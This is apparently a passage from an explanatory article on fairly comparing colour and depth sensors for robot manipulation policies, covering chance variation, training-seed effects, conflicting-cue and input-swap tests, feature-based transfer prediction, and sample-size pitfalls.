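An exact McNemar test checks whether the net change could be due to chance. It counts only the episodes whose outcome changed and treats each as a fair coin toss. With 25 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 10 occurs about 42% of the time, so a 15-to-10 split would be weak evidence that depth helped.

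Counts of fixed and broken episodes need more care, because outcomes can change even when the agent doesn't. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested policies twice on a physical arm with the same ten object placements. The outcome changed in 40 of 120 repeated trials. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), two runs of one policy with the same random seeds had the same outcome in only 46 of 64 episodes. If an agent has a 20% chance of failing in any episode, rerunning it unchanged will, on average, appear to fix 16% of episodes and break another 16%.

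Developers should first run the old agent twice and compare the results, to learn how many changes to expect from chance. They can also repeat each scene several times and compare the two agents' failure rates scene by scene. Repeats of one scene aren't independent evidence, so *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) keeps each scene's repeats together when estimating uncertainty. Developers should also check that the episodes they compare match. In *ChunkTrust* (2026), only 62 of 100 combinations of task and setting kept exactly matched episodes, because the simulator failed to build some of the scenes.

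Two trained networks may perform differently on matched episodes for reasons other than their sensors. Cowling trained two Diffusion Policy models on the same 100 demonstrations with different random seeds. One succeeded in six of ten trials, while the other failed all ten, then all ten again in a second test. If only one of them had used depth, the difference would have seemed to come from the sensor. Rasool and colleagues guarded against this by training each version eight times and treating each training run, not each episode, as one observation.

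### Attacking each sensor in turn

A fair comparison includes conditions that are hard for each sensor. A test that changes only the lighting will usually favour depth sensors, and one that adds only glass will often favour colour cameras.

In *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), visual disturbances significantly lowered the success of an RGB policy but didn't affect DP3, which used a point cloud without colour. However, DP3's success rate changed clearly when the researchers used a different depth camera, so testing only visual disturbances would have made it look more robust than it was.

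Depth-based policies can fail completely on some materials. In *SimWeaver* (2026), the depth-based policy DP3 failed at all five cloth-handling tasks on a real robot. Even a careful offline scan of the scene was missing large parts of the table and arm and had almost no points on the silk. But a policy that uses colour images may fail too. *StereoPolicy* (2026) describes a glass cup that partly or completely disappeared from the depth data when the robot lifted it. The study's own policy, which used a pair of colour images, hung up the cup in only 3 of 20 trials.

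Researchers also need to check that the task is still possible. Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the camera moved and found that a required object never appeared in the image in about 5% of the camera tests. They found no such cases in one set of trials where OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 23%, so the policy was at fault there.

Tests like these can show that a weakness exists and how severe a change must be to expose it, but estimating how often the robot will meet that change requires records from the place where it will work, such as a log of the lighting or of the share of missing depth pixels.

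### Making the true and spurious cues disagree

Researchers can check whether a policy uses a spurious cue by testing it in scenes where relying on that cue would lead to a different action from relying on the true one. In the earlier example of two laboratories with different wall colours and table heights, swapping the wall colours could mislead only the colour policy, while swapping the table heights could mislead both the colour and depth policies. Running both tests would show whether depth had removed the shortcut or only replaced wall colour with table height.

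It helps to test with the spurious cue removed as well as reversed. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tests image classifiers on pictures in which an object's texture suggests the wrong class and on others in which the texture is weak or absent. A classifier that fails only when the texture is misleading has learned to recognise the object but relies on the texture when the two conflict. One that fails in both cases may never have learned the object's shape.

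In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) used similar tests to find which visual cue misleads a robot policy and at what stage of the task. They trained ACT on 100 simulated demonstrations of putting an object in a container, with both in random positions. The policy succeeded in 99.7% of scenes without distractors. They then added distractor objects and containers that matched the right ones in colour, in shape or in neither, and scored picking, lifting and placing separately.

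With three extra objects of the target's colour, the policy picked the right object in 39.2% of trials. After a correct pick, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time, and after a lift it placed the object correctly 95.5% of the time. With two extra containers of the right shape, it picked correctly in 97.5% of trials but placed the object correctly in 33.9% of the trials that reached that stage. Multiplying the stages gives similar overall success rates, about 35% in the first case and at most 33% in the second, even though the policy confused objects of the same colour in the first and containers of the same shape in the second.

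A depth camera would capture the matching shapes but not the matching colours, so it might prevent many of the picking errors and leave the placing errors. Chavan and colleagues didn't test depth, and they warn that the roles of colour and shape may be specific to the objects they used.

With a mixture of all the extra objects and containers, the original policy succeeded at this task 14% of the time. Pasting extra objects into the training images raised success to 64%. A fuller method, which also guided the policy's attention and gave it a cropped picture of the target, reached 88.5%. On a physical arm with the mixture, the original policy failed all 20 trials, and the fuller method succeeded in 12.

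Ignoring irrelevant changes was not enough to place objects reliably. The internal features of the policy trained only with pasted objects changed the least when extra containers appeared, but after lifting the object, the policy placed it correctly only 66% of the time. The fuller method, whose features held more information about the container's position, did so 100% of the time.

Tests with conflicting cues have a limit, however. They can reveal dependence only on the cues that researchers think of varying.

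### Blanking or swapping one input

Researchers can also keep the scene the same and change one sensor's reading, either by blanking it or by replacing it with a plausible reading from another scene. Blanking can overstate how much a policy relies on an input, as the tests with blank depth maps showed.

Swapping in a wrong input also shows whether a policy follows it. In *ResCue* (2026), a policy received a mask marking the object it should handle. Removing the mask lowered success from 56.5% to 46.9%, and marking the wrong object lowered it further. When Chavan and colleagues gave their policy a picture of the wrong cup, it chose that cup 35–91% of the time, up from 0–1%. The picture did not show where the cup was, so the policy must have used it to decide which cup to look for.

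*Sensing Which Modality Matters* (2026) separates the sensors that a task needs from those it doesn't. Corrupting only the unnecessary ones shouldn't change the policy's behaviour, so any change points to a dependence that could cause failures later. One version of the test compares the actions the policy chooses on recorded frames with and without the corruption, which takes little effort because the robot doesn't have to move. A different action doesn't always cause a failure, though, so a second version runs the whole task.

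Corrupting only the policy's input can miss some effects of a sensor fault, because other parts of the robot may use the same reading. In LIBERO-RIG, position noise did no harm when it was added only to the policy's input. When Cui and colleagues added it to the position that the arm's controller used, an error of 2 cm cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 96% to 47%. A real fault in the joint sensors would affect both the policy and the controller.

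None of these tests shows whether the robot would do better without the sensor. Finding out requires training a separate policy without it, which is why Rasool and colleagues measured benefit as well as reliance.

### Predicting transfer from learned features

Testing every sensor under every shift takes a lot of robot time, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the results from a network's features. In the largest such study described here, *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (2022), Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues trained 240 image encoders and 11,520 policies for a robotic finger that had to reach or push a cube. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.)

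Träuble and colleagues trained each encoder on simulated images with cubes of eight colours to summarise an image in ten numbers. They then froze the encoder and trained policies by reinforcement learning with only four of the colours. They tested the policies on the other four colours, then on colours the encoder had not seen either, on a sphere instead of a cube, and finally on a real robot.

To predict which policies would transfer, they trained a small network on some colours to estimate facts such as the cube's position from the ten numbers. They then measured its errors on other colours or on real photographs. This took about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a reaching policy.

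A policy's reward in training predicted how well it would do with colours in the encoder's training data, but not with colours new to the encoder. The small network's accuracy under a similar shift usefully predicted performance in both cases, mainly because of its accuracy on the cube's position and rotation. Its accuracy on real photographs also helped predict which of 960 reaching policies would work on the real robot. Encoders that stored each property in a separate number had no advantage after controlling for the amount of information in the features, although many researchers had expected them to help.

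A developer could adapt this method to sensors by predicting an object's position from colour features in dim light and from the features of depth images with holes. But Träuble and colleagues compared encoders for colour images only, so we don't know whether the score would rank different sensors correctly. Features can also contain information that the policy doesn't use, as the work on task scrubbing showed.

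*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) reports that policy success correlates strongly with how accurately the state of the simulated scene can be predicted from visual features, even when the encoder keeps training with the policy. A narrower score, based on how well features separate objects from the background, predicted success on one benchmark but much less well on the others. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a world model's accuracy in predicting rewards is related to generalisation, but cautions that the shifts in that study were mild and resembled those the agent had met in training.

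Gerigk and colleagues look at the features from which the policy computes its action. In a scene with conflicting cues, their "action margin" measures whether these features are closer to those for the instructed task or to those for the task that the spurious cue suggests:

m = (distance to instructed task − distance to cue's task) / distance between the two

A positive margin means the features are closer to the cue's task. Across 21 combinations of model and camera viewpoint, shortcuts were more frequent when the margin was higher (rank correlation 0.83). Researchers can compute the margin without robot trials, but they must already know which cue to test.

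A video model can also simulate the robot's surroundings. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used one to predict how policies would perform with new backgrounds, distracting objects and target objects. The predictions correlated strongly with real results, especially for backgrounds and distractors. All the policies did badly with new target objects, which made the policies hard to tell apart.

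### Common faults in published comparisons

Many comparisons damage one sensor's readings and leave the other's perfect. The RGB-D agents in *RobustNav* received clean depth while dirt covered the colour camera's lens, and Nakura and colleagues gave DP3 perfect masks of the cabinet. These tests can isolate one effect, but they don't show which sensor would do better on a real robot.

Differences in encoders can also hide the effect of a sensor. In the study by Rasool and colleagues, someone who compared ResNet-18 with depth (58%) to DINOv2 without depth (76%) would wrongly conclude that depth hurt performance.

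How much of a model is trained can matter even more. Cowling fine-tuned π0.5 twice on the same demonstrations. The model succeeded in 4 of 110 trials when only 0.07% of its weights were adjusted, and in 130 of 200 when the whole part that chooses actions was trained. The amount of data can also change a ranking. With 25 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and ACT in 11. With 100, π0.5 succeeded in 30 and ACT in 37, although the difference at 100 could be chance. A sensor that looks better with few demonstrations may have no advantage with many.

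Some papers report only how far success drops, which can make a weak agent look better than a stronger one. In LIBERO-RIG, moving the wrist camera left the success rate of NORA, a VLA, at 84%. Cosmos Policy dropped from 97% to 88% but still succeeded more often than NORA. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem in a lighting test on a real robot by comparing both the drop and the remaining success rate. Their policy had the smallest drop and the highest remaining success rate.

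Small numbers of episodes cause another common problem. For a success rate s measured over n independent episodes, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

If an agent succeeds in 80% of 100 episodes, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. For the difference between two such agents tested on separate episodes, the margin is about 11 points. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the margin at about 30 points for ten episodes and a success rate near 50%. According to *Physical AI* (2026), reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy.

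Even a large number of episodes can give false confidence if they cover only a few tasks. Cui and colleagues pooled 168,000 episodes at their middle severity level. Treating these as independent put the success rate between 76.5% and 76.9%, but allowing for similar results within each task widened the range to 74.2% to 78.9%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts.

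Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines such scores with a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. This combination needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods.

It also helps to test each condition separately. In the invented example, 100 randomly chosen episodes would include only about ten with reflective surfaces. If depth fails in 70% of those, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points with ten reflective episodes and 9 with 100. The developer could then recalculate the total for each new workplace without repeating the tests, as long as they had already covered the conditions there.
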